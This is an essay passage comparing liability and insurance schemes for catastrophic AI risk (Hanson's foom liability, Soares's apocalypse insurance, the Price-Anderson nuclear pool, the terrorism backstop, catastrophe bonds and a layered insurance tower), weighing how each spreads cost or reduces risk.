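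The right values for *M* and *F* in Hanson's formula depend on how dangerous foom is. He hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could at least bargain over these two numbers. He later added that only part of the money should go to the victims and the rest to a much broader group. That seems wise, since a company might otherwise profit from letting a rogue agent in. A LessWrong post, also called *Foom Liability*, initially treats the idea as a near-total ban on advanced AI but ends up recommending it over a ban, with compulsory insurance of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious developers.

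### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that imposing a risk on people without being able to pay for it is a form of theft. Since nobody could collect after extinction, he says developers should pay everyone in advance for the risk they impose, without waiting for a near miss. In the earlier example, a $1 billion expected loss shared among eight billion people comes to about 12 cents each.

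Higher estimates of the risk lead to much larger payments. One commenter used forecasters' 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its output. The payments, spread over 77 years, came to about $100 billion a year. Anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year on the same basis.

Soares did not expect any government to adopt this, and he favors an international halt to advanced AI development enforced by states. He wanted to show that libertarians who believe the risk is large can demand that developers pay or stop without abandoning their principles. He is persuasive on that narrower point. Libertarians already accept that a factory should pay for poisoning its neighbors with lead dust, and the main difference with a deadly risk is that the victims must be paid before the harm occurs.

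Commenters raised several objections to the mechanism. A payment made before any loss is not really insurance. Some people would not accept any amount of money for a large risk of death, so if everyone had to consent, one person could stop a developer. If lawmakers set the price, they would be punishing companies for harm they have not done, and could abuse that discretion against harmless activities. A developer might also offer people a slightly larger share of the wealth it hoped to create, which would cost it nothing today.

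The first three objections imply that Soares's scheme is either a ban, if every person must agree to the price, or a compulsory tax based on an official's estimate of the danger, if an official sets it. Weil discussed such taxes with Filan and preferred liability, because a tax on the size of a model would charge careful and careless developers alike. He added that if officials could measure each model's danger well enough to tax it accurately, they could instead decide whether to allow it.

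### Pooled liability for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American example of a scheme for losses too large for one company. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (updated July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) give the figures used here. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, and the average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025. If an accident costs the public more than that coverage, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments, called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident, could total about $15 billion. With the site's own insurance and a possible 5 percent surcharge on the premiums, about $16.3 billion is available for one accident.

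The industry owes nothing above that limit. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the act does not specify a source of funds. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full sum. In return for the limit, owners must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. The system has never had a serious test, because no accident has exceeded the private insurance. The Three Mile Island accident cost insurers about $71 million.

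The private insurance layer can reduce risk because insurers inspect plants and adjust premiums. The second layer, funded by retrospective premiums, gives each utility a financial stake in every other utility's safety, which helps explain why the industry paid for INPO's inspectors. But the owner of the damaged reactor pays no more into this layer than any other utility, however careless it was. The owner does lose the reactor and must clean up the site, for which the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance.

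The limit on liability protects nuclear plant owners from the largest losses, and critics call that a subsidy. The Congressional Budget Office defines the subsidy's value as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the limit. In 2008 it estimated that this was probably less than 1 percent of the lifetime cost of power from a new plant. Dubin and Rothwell had earlier estimated a much larger subsidy, but Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, concluded that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the figure by a factor of four to ten.

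All such estimates depend on the probability of the worst accidents. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, the expected losses above the liability limit are about $840,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, they are $8.4 million, several times what a site pays for its private insurance. Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, considers the subsidy significant and notes that even the lowest official estimate of Fukushima's costs is more than 15 times the American pool. The Congressional Research Service finds a smaller gap. It counts only Fukushima's damage to the public, which exceeded $90 billion, and estimates that the limit for an accident involving three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. By either count, taxpayers or victims would bear a large part of the loss.

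Free-market writers disagree about the remedy. In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine, Heyes (2002) argued that investors choose well when they face the full consequences of their decisions. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, complains that Congress has extended Price-Anderson, supposedly a temporary law, five times, most recently until 2065. In an exchange on Econlib (2005), one economist thought a regulator could balance the costs and benefits of safety better than lawsuits could, while Lynne Kiesling doubted that a central authority under political pressure could do so. Price-Anderson's defenders answer that it would pay victims faster and more reliably than an ordinary lawsuit would. They are probably right about compensation, but the liability limit could still make nuclear operators less careful.

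### The terrorism backstop

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers. Congress created one for terrorism in 2002, after insurers stopped covering it. Under the backstop's 2019 renewal, which runs through 2027, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack that costs the industry more than $200 million, each insurer first pays claims equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the program. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, until the annual total reaches $100 billion.

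An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million. The government would pay $800 million of the remaining $1 billion, and the insurer would pay the other $200 million. The Treasury charges nothing in advance but recovers some of its costs through later surcharges on policyholders.

This brought insurers back to the market, but it mainly spreads cost. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard, whereas Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue. A free backstop would do more damage in AI, because an AI developer is itself a source of the danger and chooses how much to spend on reducing it. The owner of an office tower, by contrast, can do little to prevent terrorism, and precautions at one building may only send attackers to another.

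### Catastrophe bonds and shared liability for AI

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of taxpayers. An insurer might sell a $200 million bond and place the money in a trust. Investors earn more interest than they would on a safe bond, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry that the investors will default.

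That security is expensive. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. The whole market for these bonds, which mostly cover storms and earthquakes, was worth more than $50 billion in 2025, far less than a trillion-dollar disaster would cost. Investors and insurers could also argue for years about whether an AI model had caused a pandemic, whereas an earthquake's magnitude is easy to verify.

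Some economists hope the bonds would at least reveal how large the risk is. If investors demand 6 percentage points more interest than on a safe bond, they presumably believe the chance of losing everything in a year is no higher than about 6 percent. But they may believe it is 1 percent and want the other five points for taking on a risk they do not understand. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more than investors do, so the interest rate would be a poor measure of the risk unless someone audited the developer. The bonds reduce risk only if safer developers pay less interest.

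Under a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), if a developer caused losses that would bankrupt it, its rivals would have to cover the excess. Unlike reactor owners, they would pay in proportion to their risk. A formula would set each share using factors such as computing power and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses formulas to charge banks. A developer with a quarter of the measured risk would owe $5 billion of a $20 billion excess.

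The proposal gives developers a reason to watch one another, but the two inputs it names measure a developer's size better than how careful it is, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. To reward safety, the formula would need to include inspectors' findings, weighed by someone independent. The loss would also be spread over only a handful of AI developers, compared with 95 reactors under Price-Anderson. Each developer would owe billions, perhaps just after the disaster had destroyed much of its market value.

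### A layered scheme

Trout and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a tower of insurance cover, with private layers at the bottom and public layers above them. The example below adds a charge for losses that no layer could pay. The layers pay in order from the bottom up, and the dollar figures are illustrative.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Reduces risk or spreads cost? | Where it needs government |
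|---|---|---|---|
| Above $200 billion | Nobody afterwards; developers pay beforehand, through near-miss awards or a yearly charge | Reduces risk if the charge roughly matches the danger | **Estimate** the danger; **compel** payment and the reporting of near misses |
| $20 billion to $200 billion | Taxpayers | Spreads cost, unless developers pay a fee that reflects their risk | **Pay** claims; **estimate** the fee; **compel** developers to pay it |
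| $2 billion to $20 billion | All frontier developers, after the disaster | Reduces risk if they can inspect one another | **Compel** membership and payment; **estimate** each developer's share |
| $100 million to $2 billion | An insurer that the developers own, partly through catastrophe bonds | Insurer's inspections reduce risk; bonds mostly spread cost | **Compel** developers to buy cover |
| Up to $100 million | The responsible developer | Reduces risk | **Compel** payment, through the courts |

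In a $50 billion disaster, the responsible developer would pay $100 million, the insurer $1.9 billion, the industry $18 billion and the government $30 billion. Victims would recover everything a court awarded them. In a $10 trillion disaster, the private layers would cover 0.2 percent of the loss and the government layer another 1.8 percent. The remaining 98 percent would go unpaid unless Congress provided more money.

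The incentives divide the same way. If the $10 trillion disaster has a 0.01 percent chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $1 billion a year. The private layers account for $2 million of that and the government layer for $18 million. The other $980 million influences developers only if an official, a legislature or a jury puts a price on it beforehand. The scheme could therefore handle moderately large accidents with limited government help, but for the largest ones it relies on the same uncertain estimate a licensor would use.

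Charging developers for a model's danger has one advantage over licensing, because a developer can go ahead if it expects the model to earn more than the charge, whereas a licensor only approves or refuses. Weil suggested to Filan that a regulator could set how much insurance a model needs, based on the worst harm it might do, and let an insurer decide whether to sell that coverage. No insurer could sell enough to cover a potential $10 trillion loss, so the requirement would block the model unless the regulator lowered it.

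The layers can also conflict. Unpredictable punitive awards would make insurers less willing to cover developers, and Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring such awards would make liability easier to insure. Weil, one of their co-authors, wants to expand punitive awards. A fixed schedule of penalties, closer to Hanson's formula, might make expanded awards compatible with insurance, because insurers would know in advance what each kind of near miss would cost.

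A government that promises a backstop before a disaster can set conditions, and Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, transparency and fees. They would also have the government share summary results from its classified tests so that insurers could set better prices. After a disaster, the government would have much less bargaining power, because businesses would have lost their cover and would want immediate relief, as they did after September 11. Congress would need to tie the fees to risk from the start, because Price-Anderson's repeated extensions suggest that an industry will not readily give up a limit on its liability once it has one.
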